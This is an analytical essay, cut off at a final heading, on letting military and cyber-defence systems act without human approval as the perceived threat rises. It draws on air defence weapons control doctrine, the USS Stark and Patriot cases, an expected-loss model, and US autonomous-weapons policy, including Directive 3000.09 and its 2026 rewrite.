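# Tying an AI system's permitted autonomy to the perceived threat, and how it fails

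## How a threat level can decide what a system may do alone

Under threat-conditioned autonomy, an automated or AI system may do more without human approval when the people in charge of it judge the threat to be higher. For example, a gun may need an officer's consent for every shot in quiet times but fire by itself during a raid, and a network security program may be allowed to shut down machines on its own once its owners believe an intruder is inside. Armed forces have run air defences on this principle for decades, using the orders "hold", "tight" and "free" to set how sure a unit must be before it fires. Several AI companies' safety frameworks have a related competitor clause, which makes the safeguards on a model or a delay in its release depend on what rival developers do.

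Letting a system act alone when the threat level is high addresses the problem that an attack may not leave time for human approval. It also removes a human check on the system because of a judgement that may be wrong. US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

### Autonomy, approval and supervision

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision rather than an ability. An AI agent is a software system that takes actions in its surroundings, and its autonomy is how far its developer means it to operate without its user. A very capable agent therefore has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each step, while a weak one that can use only a calculator has a good deal if it runs all day with nobody watching.

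Weapons show the same gap between what a machine can do and what its owners let it do. Anduril markets its Altius drone with an operator who only supervises, and the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. Yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final call on each target, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) builds a five-level scale of "allowed autonomy" on this distinction. Threat-conditioned autonomy changes only what a machine is permitted to do. An order can change that permission in a minute, but it doesn't change the machine's ability to tell friend from foe.

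Engineers usually describe human control by the person's position relative to a decision loop. As *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) defines the terms, a human in the loop must approve an action before the system takes it, which suits infrequent decisions, such as planning a trajectory. A human on the loop watches the system act and gives it guidance, which suits work too fast for a person to approve each step. When the human is out of the loop, the system acts independently, perhaps after some initial instructions.

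The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the American forces, makes similar distinctions. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further input once someone has activated it. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning a person can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that no American policy requires a human in the loop, though officials and commentators often cite such a requirement. In a 2026 memorandum, the White House told the Pentagon to review the directive within 90 days, so the definitions may change.

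Approval and supervision can look alike on an organisation chart, but they differ in what happens if the officer does nothing. A system that needs approval waits, so an absent or overloaded officer may let an incoming attack through, whereas a supervised system goes ahead and may attack something that is not a threat.

Supervision also works only while there is still something to stop. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) separates who must approve an action from whether anyone can undo it. Whether it can be undone depends only on the action, whatever the threat level. A security program can reconnect a laptop that it cut off by mistake an hour earlier, but nobody can recall a shell that has been fired.

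### Signal, schedule and reset

A threat-conditioned arrangement has three parts. The threat signal is the reading, estimate or claim of danger that permission depends on, whether or not it is right. The permission schedule is the rule for what the system may do alone at each threat level. The reset is the return to the stricter permission after the threat has passed.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) sets out five levels of autonomy. At A0 a system may only observe. At A1 it may analyse and propose, at A2 it may act once a human has approved, at A3 it may act alone within set bounds, and at A4 it may also hand bounded authority to subordinate systems. These levels become a permission schedule, in the sense used here, only when somebody ties them to a judgement of danger.

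A harbour might have a radar, a camera and a gun that can shoot down small drones. At threat level green, the system tracks whatever it detects and proposes targets, and the gun stays unloaded (A1). At amber, it may fire after the duty officer approves (A2). At red, it fires by itself at anything small and fast that comes within two kilometres, while the officer watches and can press a stop button (A3).

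On a Monday, a naval intelligence office reports that a drone has struck another port up the coast. That report is the threat signal. At nine in the evening the harbour commander orders red. Under a schedule that a committee wrote the year before, this order allows the gun to fire without human approval. During the night it shoots down two drones on its own, one carrying explosives and the other belonging to a firm that inspects cranes.

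By Thursday there have been no further attacks. If the order for red expires after 72 hours, the harbour returns to amber that evening unless the commander renews it. If the order has no expiry, someone has to decide to lower the level, and that person will be blamed if a drone arrives on Friday. The gun may therefore still be allowed to fire by itself in the spring because of one report from a Monday in autumn.

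Each part can fail even when the others work. The explosion up the coast may have been a gas leak. The schedule may let the gun fire on its own at every small aircraft when the report concerned only one type of drone. The reset may never happen. An analyst supplied the signal, a committee wrote the schedule and the commander is responsible for the reset, so the gun can shoot down the crane inspectors' drone even if all of them act reasonably.

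### Rules that tighten as danger rises

Most safety rules work the other way round, restricting a system more as the danger grows. The U.S. Department of Defense directive asks for safety mechanisms, protection against tampering and operator controls that match the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, so a more dangerous weapon needs stronger ones. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the version that Feng and colleagues cite, classed systems with even low-level autonomous capabilities as significantly higher risk. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025), which deals with the centres where analysts watch over an organisation's computers, calls human judgement especially critical in incidents that are ambiguous, novel or high-risk.

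*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) gives a small, exact example of tightening a system's autonomy. Its program predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon on a given day, then either acts on the prediction or refers the case to an expert. In the main scenario, a missed warm day carries a penalty of 100 units, a false alarm 3 and a review 1. If the reviewer is perfect, the program should refer a day it calls safe when the chance of error exceeds 1%, and a day it calls warm when the chance exceeds 33%. When conditions look unlike anything in the training data, a gate raises the assumed chance of error to at least one half, which in that scenario sends the case to the expert.

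Tightening rules respond to harm that the system itself might do through error or misuse, while loosening rules respond to outside harm that the system is there to prevent. One event often raises both dangers. If a new type of drone appears off the harbour, the commander has more reason to fire quickly and more reason to distrust a classifier that has never encountered one. The gate of Yu and colleagues would require a person at that moment, but level red has just reduced that person's role. Within a few paragraphs, the Pentagon's directive both scales safeguards to consequences and exempts some supervised weapons from a senior review if they defend against "time-critical or saturation attacks".

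The tightening rule is not necessarily the safe one. When Yu and colleagues moved their program to ten other river stations, where cases can wait for an expert, the gate flagged every case. Sending everything to review was the cheapest policy at eight of those stations, but only on the assumption that reviewers never made mistakes and never ran out of time.

### What waiting can cost

On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the first missile was launched at 21:07 and struck at 21:09. The ship's Phalanx, a radar-controlled gun that in automatic mode can fire at an incoming missile without human input, was on standby. The captain, Glenn Brindel, said he had kept it in manual so that it would not fire on friendly aircraft or ships in crowded waters, and could not switch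 it over in time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark’s Failure to Detect Missile*.

The case is only suggestive evidence for loosening limits on autonomy. Industry sources questioned the captain's reasoning, since a crew could program the gun to look only for objects moving at the speed of a rocket. According to the Naval Institute's account, automatic mode might have stopped both missiles if the ship had also turned broadside to the attacker, but they may have come in along the edge of the gun's blind zone. The crew also wasted time. At 21:03, a minute after the jet's radar first locked on to the ship, a radar operator asked to send the aircraft a warning, and the officer on watch answered, "No, wait." A faster response by the crew might have helped as much as giving the gun more autonomy. Still, the crew had two minutes once the missile was in the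 air, so a procedure that took three would have been too slow.

The general point also applies outside weapons. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes software assistants that rescheduled meetings for a research group. An early version asked its user whether he would attend, then waited indefinitely for an answer while his colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant decided alone, and one assistant then cancelled the group's weekly meeting by mistake. To account for both failures, they defined the value of a decision as its expected quality, given who makes it, minus the harm caused by waiting for it. A person who decides better than the machine can still be the wrong one to ask if that harm grows fast enough. In their experiments, the agents decided alone more often as the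 penalty for handing over control increased.

The same argument is stronger in network defence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that when a program can repair a software flaw in seconds, an approval step becomes a bottleneck and people will remove it for that reason. This prediction supports the case for a written schedule, because a commander who expects the check to disappear in a crisis may prefer to settle beforehand when it is dropped and within what limits. Choosing to keep the human check at all times also harms the people hit by attacks that are missed as a result.

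### When delegation pays

How dangerous must things be before the machine should act alone? Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed to settle such questions by expected value, from the rates at which the human and the automation each miss real events and raise false alarms, the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, and the prior probability that there is anything to detect. Their test needs one addition here, the price of delay. Take a single contact, an object that the harbour's radar has picked up, and let

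- p be the chance that the contact is hostile,
- d the chance that waiting for approval lets a hostile contact through,
- M the cost of a missed attack,
- F the cost of a wrong engagement,
- a the rate at which the system, acting alone, engages harmless contacts,
- h the same rate when a human reviews each shot.

If the gun waits for approval, the expected loss is p·d·M from attacks that get through plus (1−p)·h·F from harmless contacts that it hits anyway. If it acts alone the loss is (1−p)·a·F, on the simplifying and generous assumption that it stops every hostile contact. Delegation pays when the first loss is larger than the second, which comes to

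**p·d·M > (1−p)·(a−h)·F**

On the left is what waiting costs, and on the right is what the human check saves.

As an invented example, suppose a missed attack and a wrong engagement each count as 100 units of harm. Suppose also that waiting lets through 30% of hostile contacts (d = 0.3), and that the gun hits 2% of harmless contacts when it acts alone (a = 0.02) and 0.5% with review (h = 0.005). The left side is then 30p and the right side is 1.5(1−p), and they balance at p = 1.5/31.5, or about 4.8%. In a raid where one contact in five is hostile, the sides are 6 and 1.2, so the gun should fire alone. On a quiet day when one contact in 4,000 is hostile, they are about 0.0075 and 1.5, so the human check prevents about 200 times as much expected harm as it causes.

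The gap between those two days matters more than the exact threshold. Suppose intelligence shows that the danger is ten times the usual level, which any commander would call alarming. One contact in 400 would then be hostile, and the check would still do about 20 times as much good as harm. On these numbers, the share of hostile contacts would have to rise about 190-fold before loosening the check did more good than harm. A threat level based on words like "elevated" gives no assurance that the share has risen anywhere near that much.

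The threshold also depends on the other terms. If a wrong engagement could mean shooting down an airliner and F is 1,000, the threshold rises from 4.8% to 33%. It rises by the same amount if better displays let the officer decide ten times as reliably in time, so that d falls to 0.03. Speeding up approval can therefore partly substitute for removing it. The threshold falls if reviewers make more mistakes. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that review quality can fall when requests for approval come too often or under time pressure, and both happen in a raid. If h climbs to 0.015, the check saves only a third as much and the threshold drops to 1.6%. If h reaches a, human review only adds delay. Yu and colleagues found a similar limit in their river data, where review improved accuracy only when the reviewer was right more often than the program, which was right about 93% of the time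 on the same cases.

The gun's error rate may also change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models an AI agent whose unreviewed mistakes feed into its later actions, so that harm per action grows with the share of actions that nobody reviews. For an agent whose expected harm per unreviewed action is about a third of the cost of reviewing it, the best share to leave unreviewed is 0.78 rather than 1. A harbour gun that mistakes its own first shot for incoming fire would have the same problem, which a fixed value of *a* does not capture.

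### Believed odds and true odds

The commander has to apply the rule using his own estimate of p, but the losses depend on the true value. Yu and colleagues say that their own rule likewise holds only to the extent that the estimated probabilities are accurate.

Suppose the commander believes that one contact in five is hostile, when the true rate is still one in 4,000. He calculates that letting the gun fire alone gains 4.8 units per contact, but it actually loses about 1.5. Over 4,000 contacts, the gun hits about 80 harmless ones instead of the 20 it would hit with review, while the harbour avoids an average of 0.3 missed attacks. The commander's reasoning is correct except for his initial estimate of how many contacts are hostile.

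A commander can also underestimate the threat. On the Stark, the weapons control officer believed the ship was at White, a lower state of readiness, so he had not set up his console for Yellow, the next one up. If the harbour's commander puts the threat at one contact in 4,000 when it is one in five, keeping the human check loses 4.8 units per contact, about three times the loss from wrongly removing it. That is a fair reason for a commander to lean towards red when in doubt, as long as the doubt does not last long. Keeping the check through a raid of 50 contacts loses an extra 240 units, while a mistaken red over a quiet stretch of 4,000 contacts loses nearly 6,000.

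## How air defence loosens and tightens permission to fire

American air defenders use separate settings for how likely an attack is, how sure a crew must be of an aircraft's identity, and whether a person must act before the weapon launches. A commander can change one without changing the others, which the harbour's single scale of green, amber and red did not allow.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), a manual shared by all the American services, gives the standard definitions. The Joint Chiefs issued a newer edition in April 2023, and the Air Force then compared its own manual with the new text. Its *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* lists changes including a relabelled chart and a reworded definition, but none to the orders described here.

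### Hold, tight and free

Air defence uses three weapons control statuses to set when a unit may fire. Under weapons hold, the most restrictive, a unit may fire only in self-defence or on the order of a proper higher authority. Under weapons tight, the normal status, it may fire only on targets identified as hostile under the current rules of engagement, the directives on when forces may fight. Under weapons free, the least restrictive, it may fire on any target "not positively identified as friendly".

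Under hold, the crew needs no particular proof of identity, because a higher authority makes that judgement. Tight and free differ in how the crew treats an aircraft nobody can identify. For example, a friendly pilot's transponder, the radio that answers an identification query with a code, might be broken. If the crew can't identify him, they are allowed to fire on him under free but not under tight.

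In practice the gap can be narrower, because how strict tight is depends on the local definition of "hostile". Under the U.S. Army's (2020) manual on air and missile defence, an aircraft may count as hostile if, for example, it begins an attack, appears to be in an attack posture, or does not give the right friendly code. If a commander treats the last of these as sufficient by itself, the broken transponder can get the pilot shot at under tight as well. Ballistic missiles pose less of a problem because crews recognise them by their trajectory and generally treat them as hostile.

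Crews have two ways to identify an aircraft. Positive identification relies on its characteristics, such as its appearance, transponder code or electronic emissions. Procedural identification relies on whether it is flying where and when friendly aircraft are supposed to fly, at the agreed height and heading. Crews usually combine the two, though the Army prefers positive identification when possible. Both methods can fail, since a friendly pilot can stray from the assigned corridor and both sides in a war may fly the same type of aircraft.

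### What a red warning changes

Air defence warnings are the threat signal in this system. White means that an attack by hostile aircraft or missiles is improbable, yellow that it is probable, and red that it is imminent or in progress. The area air defence commander, who runs air defence for a whole theatre of operations, sets the baseline warning. Regional and sector commanders below him may issue a higher warning for their own areas but not a lower one. A nervous sector commander can therefore go to red on his own, but has to persuade his superior if he wants the baseline lowered.

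According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a change of warning "should not automatically prescribe a specific action", so a red warning does not by itself make weapons free. Commanders should consider a list of possible changes, which includes changing the control status, putting weapons at higher readiness, launching alert aircraft, pulling valuable planes back and using decoys. Several of the other options are better first responses than a looser status because they reduce the damage an attack could do without adding any risk for friendly pilots.

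Commanders also have to weigh factors unrelated to the enemy when deciding how closely to control fire. The U.S. Army's list includes the density of air traffic, the number of units one headquarters must control, the phase of the operation and political sensitivities. A crowded sky is a reason to keep control tight even when the threat is high, because there are more aircraft that could be hit by mistake.

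The rules for joint engagement zones, where fighters and ground-based missiles attack targets in the same airspace at the same time, take account of both the threat and the quality of identification. However great the threat, the Joint Chiefs allow such a zone only where commanders have high confidence in their shared radar picture and in their ability to keep missiles off friendly fighters. Once commanders have that confidence, a threat from low-flying cruise missiles can justify using every available weapon, "accepting risk to friendly aircraft".

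The threat level more directly affects who may authorise a shot. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), an advisory without the authority of doctrine, describes how the area air defence commander sets the conditions and limits for others to use his authority, based on the threat level and the complexity of engagements. According to the Joint Chiefs, the area air defence commander may be the only one with authority to engage threats entering friendly airspace in a region without active conflict. When hostilities are imminent or under way, that authority may pass to regional and sector commanders. When serious air threats are imminent, the Army may even give it to the leader of an Avenger team, a small crew with short-range missiles on a vehicle.

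In American air defence, permission to fire depends on the threat, but a person has to decide each time how the threat should affect it. The Joint Chiefs also advise a control post to keep the authority to engage for as long as it can manage the battle adequately, so a rise in the threat is not by itself enough reason to delegate that authority to a lower level.

### Passing orders down and ending them

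The area air defence commander holds authority over the control status and may delegate it to subordinates. The commander declares each status for a particular area and time, and can set different ones for different weapons and types of target. For example, a weapons free zone might surround a city's government buildings while the rest of the region stays at tight or hold.

Who may approve an individual shot can also depend on the target. In the Joint Chiefs' example, short-range units decide for themselves whether to fire at cruise missiles and drones, missile batteries decide for ballistic missiles, and a sector commander or someone higher normally decides for enemy aircraft. This suits the time available and the harm a mistake could do, since a ballistic missile arrives quickly and has nobody on board, while an aircraft may carry a friendly crew or 200 passengers.

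Under centralised control, a fire unit must ask a higher headquarters for permission to engage each target, which lowers the chance of hitting a friendly aircraft. Under decentralised control, the headquarters watches and steps in only when necessary, which raises the chance of hitting a hostile aircraft as soon as it comes within range. In its manual for short-range air defence, the U.S. Army (2022) leaves the decision to engage to the individual crew for that reason, and because the weapons can be many miles from their parent headquarters.

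In air defence manuals, "autonomous" operations begin when a unit has lost all communication with its headquarters and its commander takes full responsibility for firing. The term applies regardless of what the computer is doing. The unit continues under the last status it received. If that was "free" and headquarters has since gone back to "tight", the unit has no way of knowing.

American forces generally pass a change of status by voice or tactical chat rather than over the data links that carry radar tracks, so someone at the unit has to hear or read the order and apply it. When one control post temporarily hands its authority to another, both posts and the units under them acknowledge the transfer. This reduces the risk that both posts think they are in charge, or that neither does.

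Fire control orders apply to a particular engagement. "Engage" directs or authorises a unit to fire on a named target. "Cease engagement" stops the firing sequence against that target, but the unit may keep tracking it and missiles already in flight may continue. "Hold fire" is an emergency order under which crews must stop firing and, if technically possible, prevent missiles in flight from hitting. "Hold fire" is easy to confuse with "weapons hold", a standing status that allows some shots.

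The Joint Chiefs call for "all clear" procedures to end an alert by telling forces that a warning was false or the threat has gone. Their definitions of warning red and weapons free set no time limit on either. Crews cannot stay at high alert indefinitely, and some must rest or do maintenance. But resting part of a crew does not restore weapons tight, and those still on duty may be working under the looser rule.

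### Self-defence under every status

No control status removes a unit's right to defend itself. The definition of weapons hold explicitly includes this exception, and the U.S. Army treats self-defence as inherent in every rule of engagement and weapons control procedure. Its manual also requires commanders at all levels to take whatever action is necessary to protect their forces and equipment from air or missile attack. The Joint Chiefs add that, under weapons tight or weapons free, a unit may normally engage any missile that directly threatens it, "friend or foe".

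The argument for the exception is that waiting can be deadly, as it was on the Stark. Few crews under attack would obey a rule that made them wait for a headquarters to answer the radio.

The exception also lets a crew's own reading of danger override the commander's setting. Suppose the area commander has ordered hold because the sky is full of returning friendly aircraft. A radar operator who believes that one of them is a missile diving at his battery is still allowed to fire, even though the commander knows the aircraft are friendly. The operator's decision rests on a few seconds of data on one screen. Tightening the status cannot prevent this error, because even the tightest status keeps the exception. Better identification can prevent it, and so can keeping friendly aircraft away from flight paths that look like an attack.

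The scope of the self-defence exception is also uncertain. The U.S. Air Force notes that it may or may not extend to defending others, and that special instructions normally settle the matter. A crew guarding an airfield under hold needs to know whether the exception lets it fire when a bomb is falling on the runway two kilometres away.

### Status and automation mode

The automation mode is a separate setting from the control status. It determines whether the weapon fires by itself or waits for an operator. A Patriot battery, for example, needs an operator's approval to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it needs only an operator's supervision.

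The Army's list of fire control orders reflects this separation. One order, "engage hold", prevents a system in automatic mode from automatically engaging a specified target. It applies only to Patriot and to THAAD, a system that shoots down ballistic missiles, and crews use it mainly to avoid firing twice at the same target. The order gives crews a way to control an automatic weapon without changing its status.

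A unit under weapons tight can therefore still fire automatically. It is limited to hostile targets, but the computer may classify a target as hostile and fire on it before anyone has checked the classification. Unchecked classification and the self-defence exception both mattered in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

The Joint Chiefs accept automation because engagements are fast and matching radars to weapons is complex. They also warn that automated systems are "not infallible" and expect operators to keep exercising judgement. But in the same manual they want operators to manage by exception, stepping in only when something looks wrong. This makes judgement hard to exercise, because to catch a false classification, the operator has to notice a problem that the computer has not flagged.

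### One unidentified aircraft

A hypothetical missile battery guards a harbour. Its radar picks up an aircraft 60 kilometres away, flying level outside any approved corridor with a silent transponder. Under the local criteria, a silent transponder is not enough to classify an aircraft as hostile, so this one is "unknown". In this example, the battery's computer follows whatever status the crew has entered, and it treats anything it classes as a missile heading for the battery as a case of self-defence.

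| Status | The weapon waits for the operator | The weapon fires by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | The operator may not fire without an order. He reports the aircraft and waits. | The computer tracks the aircraft and does not launch. |
| Tight | The operator may not fire while the aircraft is unknown. He tries to identify it. | The computer does not launch while the aircraft is unknown. If it reclassifies the aircraft as hostile, it launches unless the operator stops it. |
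| Free | The operator may fire, but he can also wait for better identification. | The computer launches once the aircraft is in range, unless the operator stops it. |

Now the aircraft, which has engine trouble, drops steeply towards the harbour, and the computer reclassifies it as a missile aimed at the battery. The status no longer makes any difference, because hold, tight and free all permit firing at such a target. In automatic mode the battery launches without anyone having to check the target. If the operator has to fire the weapon himself, he still has a few seconds in which to notice that the target is slow for a missile.

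An invented example shows how the two settings combine. Suppose 1,000 friendly aircraft pass the battery, 50 of them have silent transponders, and the computer wrongly classes 10 of those as hostile. An operator who must approve each shot approves one in ten of the shots at friendly aircraft. An operator who supervises an automatic weapon has less time and stops only one in five. At tight, the battery hits one friendly aircraft if it waits for approval and eight if it fires automatically. At free, it hits five with approval and 40 without.

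On these numbers, a battery at "tight" and automatic is more dangerous to its own side than one at "free" that waits for a person. If the computer made half as many false classifications, the "tight" battery would be the less dangerous one, at four aircraft against five. To tell which battery most endangers friendly pilots, a commander therefore needs to know each one's mode, its hostile criteria and how often its classifier is wrong, as well as its status.

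### Strengths of the system

Even so, this permission schedule is well made in several respects. Its intermediate steps mean that a commander who fears drones does not have to loosen every restriction. He can order "weapons free" for small, low targets in one sector and keep the rest of the theatre at "weapons tight", so airliners and returning bombers stay under the stricter rule.

Air defence also makes a person responsible for each permission to fire. The area air defence commander is responsible for the weapons control status, and the rules specify who may approve a shot at each type of target. The Army allows commanders to delegate authority but not responsibility, so an officer who lets a team leader decide remains accountable for what the team shoots down. The officer therefore has a reason to take the authority back when the raid is over.

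The commander can also quickly withdraw the looser permission to fire. He can order a return to "weapons tight" without a committee's approval or new evidence that the danger has passed, and a "hold fire" order can reach a crew by radio within seconds. If a reported raid turns out to be a flock of birds, he can reverse his decision before the crew fires a missile.

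## Rules that free weapons and cyber-defence systems for speed or urgent need

Before an air defence commander can let a battery fire by itself, someone has to decide to build and field a weapon with that ability. In the United States, that decision falls under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive normally requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon twice. It exempts some weapons that defend against very fast or massed attacks, and it allows a waiver when the military need is urgent. Here too, the rules require less review when the danger is greater, but the review takes months and the looser permission can last as long as the weapon does.

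### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The latest public text, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design to use. They must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. They must also pass realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended. A weapon that cannot stay within those limits must stop the attack or get further input from its operator.

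The requirement for "appropriate" human judgement is loose. A 2018 government paper quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because no one level of judgement suits every weapon. A commander who decides where and when to switch on a weapon may satisfy the requirement without approving individual shots.

Autonomous weapons, unlike semi-autonomous ones, also need a senior review. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development. It needs a second approval before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

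At the first stage they check the design, the plans for testing, the risk to people and things that are not targets, and a preliminary legal review. At the second they require that tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves, and that somebody is watching for changes in its surroundings that could make it fail. If the armed forces later make substantial changes to the weapon's algorithms, mission or targets, it needs a new review.

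The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission. It expressly rejects never firing as a way to reach the lowest possible risk. It gives no figure for what is acceptable, so the three officials have to judge that for each weapon.

### Supervised defence against fast or massed attacks

A weapon can skip the senior review if an operator supervises it and it attacks equipment, rather than people, to stop "time-critical or saturation attacks". It must also be protecting a fixed site with people in it, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people aboard. The harbour gun would qualify, but it would need the review if the navy mounted it on a truck and sent it inland to attack the crews who launch the drones.

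The Department of Defense names no single official to decide whether a weapon fits the exemption. The armed services must submit the weapons that need review, so in practice the service that wants a weapon makes the first judgement about whether it is exempt. Pentagon purchasing rules must require a written record of that judgement before development and again before fielding, and a working group of officials advises services that ask.

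A weapon qualifies for the exemption based on its intended use, and nobody has to show that an attack is likely. The exemption has no expiry date, so a gun fielded under it when tensions are high remains fielded after they ease. Whether the gun may fire by itself at a given time still depends on the local commander's orders. Commanders in the field need specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon outside its exempt purpose.

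The exemption removes the judgement of three senior people from outside the service requesting the weapon. Testing requirements still apply however the Pentagon buys a weapon, and every weapon still needs a legal review.

The directive also exempts supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles on operations, without requiring the attack to be fast or massed. This exemption is harder to justify. A missed attack does less harm when nobody is aboard, so under the expected-loss rule the case for letting a weapon act alone is weaker than it is for a crewed ship, yet the directive sets fewer conditions.

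### The waiver for urgent military need

The second allowance can exempt any autonomous weapon from senior review. "In cases of urgent military need", one of the four officials who carry out the reviews may ask their superior, the deputy secretary of defense, to waive them.

The Department of Defense does not define urgent need. It requires no intelligence assessment or estimate of the consequences of delay, and it sets no end date for a waiver. The waiver does not cover the requirements for testing and legal review, which are in other parts of the directive. Under the directive, a waived weapon must therefore still pass its tests, but the three senior officials no longer have to verify that it did.

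Congress has since required the secretary of defense to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA, an archive of AI laws. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the Pentagon expects the waiver to last. The requirement also applies under any directive that replaces 3000.09.

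This is an improvement, since someone now has to write down a reason and a duration. But the act sets no maximum duration, and a waiver expected to last "until the end of hostilities" would apparently comply. Congress also learns of the waiver only afterwards, so a weapon could reach a unit, fire at the wrong aircraft and be withdrawn before the notice is due.

Outsiders cannot tell how often the Pentagon has used either route. In 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. Breaking Defense (2023) pointed out that either no proposed weapon had the features that trigger a review or the Pentagon had granted waivers. When civil society groups asked in January 2023 whether any weapon had gone through the review, an official declined to discuss individual systems, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays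 quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that journalists got the same answer that autumn. The exemptions may be so broad that the full review rarely applies, which would make the waiver less important than its critics suppose.

### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

The 2023 text may soon be replaced. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to issue an updated directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. By early December the Pentagon had apparently not published a new version, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version.

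The order's rationale is competition. It says earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy", and warns that rivals have fielded autonomous systems with little regard for human oversight. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the order as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. The memorandum also requires military AI to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllable as able to be monitored and corrected as needed.

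None of its public provisions removes an existing requirement for approval before a weapon fires. Any such change would come in the new directive, or possibly in a classified annex that the White House ordered on the same timetable.

A yearly review could lead to tighter or looser rules. As CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes, the directive has never before had a fixed revision cycle, and a set date gives officials a regular chance to tighten a rule that has gone wrong. However, the memorandum ties the review to advances in AI and does not require officials to check whether the danger that justified an exemption has passed.

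Definitions could matter as much as the exemptions. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the whole chain of software that finds a target and passes it to a weapon as a weapon system, which would bring more software under the rules. A broader definition of "operator-supervised" would remove weapons from senior review without any change to the waiver.

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a hurried rewrite. He asked what would protect troops if the new text sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited the judgement of commanders and operators. He also asked whether the Pentagon had studied how an enemy might deliberately cause an accident with an autonomous weapon. If an American gun shot down an ally's aircraft, the ally might close its bases to American forces, and an enemy could gain more from that than from an attack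 of its own.

### Faster buying and looser permission

Gallego's list mixes faster buying and fielding, which gets more weapons to units sooner, with looser permission, which lets a weapon do more before a person approves. The two are easy to confuse, but a force could buy 10,000 drones in a month and still require an operator's consent for every strike. Most of what the Pentagon announced in the second half of 2026 concerns buying and fielding.

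The plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command is the clearest case. Hegseth announced the command on 30 September, and it is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, says it aims to fix a purchasing system that cannot keep up with technology. A planning memo obtained by Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, covers careers in robotics, purchasing powers and the choice of a commander.

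Creating a command of this type requires a law. The planners wrote that if Congress does not pass one, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Delegation would give the organisation powers the Pentagon already holds, but would not by itself change when a drone may attack.

New guidance on defence against drones relates more closely to decisions to fire. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth, in a memo dated 5 November, told senior officials to record any delay or denial of their requests to employ counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and to report it to a central task force. Most of the memo concerns approvals for buying and fielding the equipment. It keeps legal reviews, which now go to the Pentagon's lawyers through the task force's own legal adviser.

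The recording rule gives anyone whose approval is needed an incentive to grant it. The rule requires a report of the decision when an official refuses to put an automatic gun beside a busy airport, but not when he agrees, even if the gun later hits a medical helicopter. Such a one-sided record can mislead badly. On the harbour gun's quiet day, waiting for approval prevented far more harm than it caused, but a register of delays would list only the harm it caused. The Pentagon could easily correct this by making officials log the risk of action as well.

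The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence act for fiscal 2027, finished on 10 June, would tighten the rules on human control. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require that operators be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that records be kept of how the weapon chose its targets. It would also ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so the committee evidently sees no conflict between wide use and close supervision.

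The draft would write the senior review into law, so the Pentagon could not abolish it by revising its own directive. It would also create a central record of failures and near misses. Deciding when a weapon should act alone requires knowing how often it picks the wrong target, and the public currently has no such figures. However, the Pentagon's testing office would have to check that the weapons work as intended, and this year's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

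### Anthropic's limits on military use

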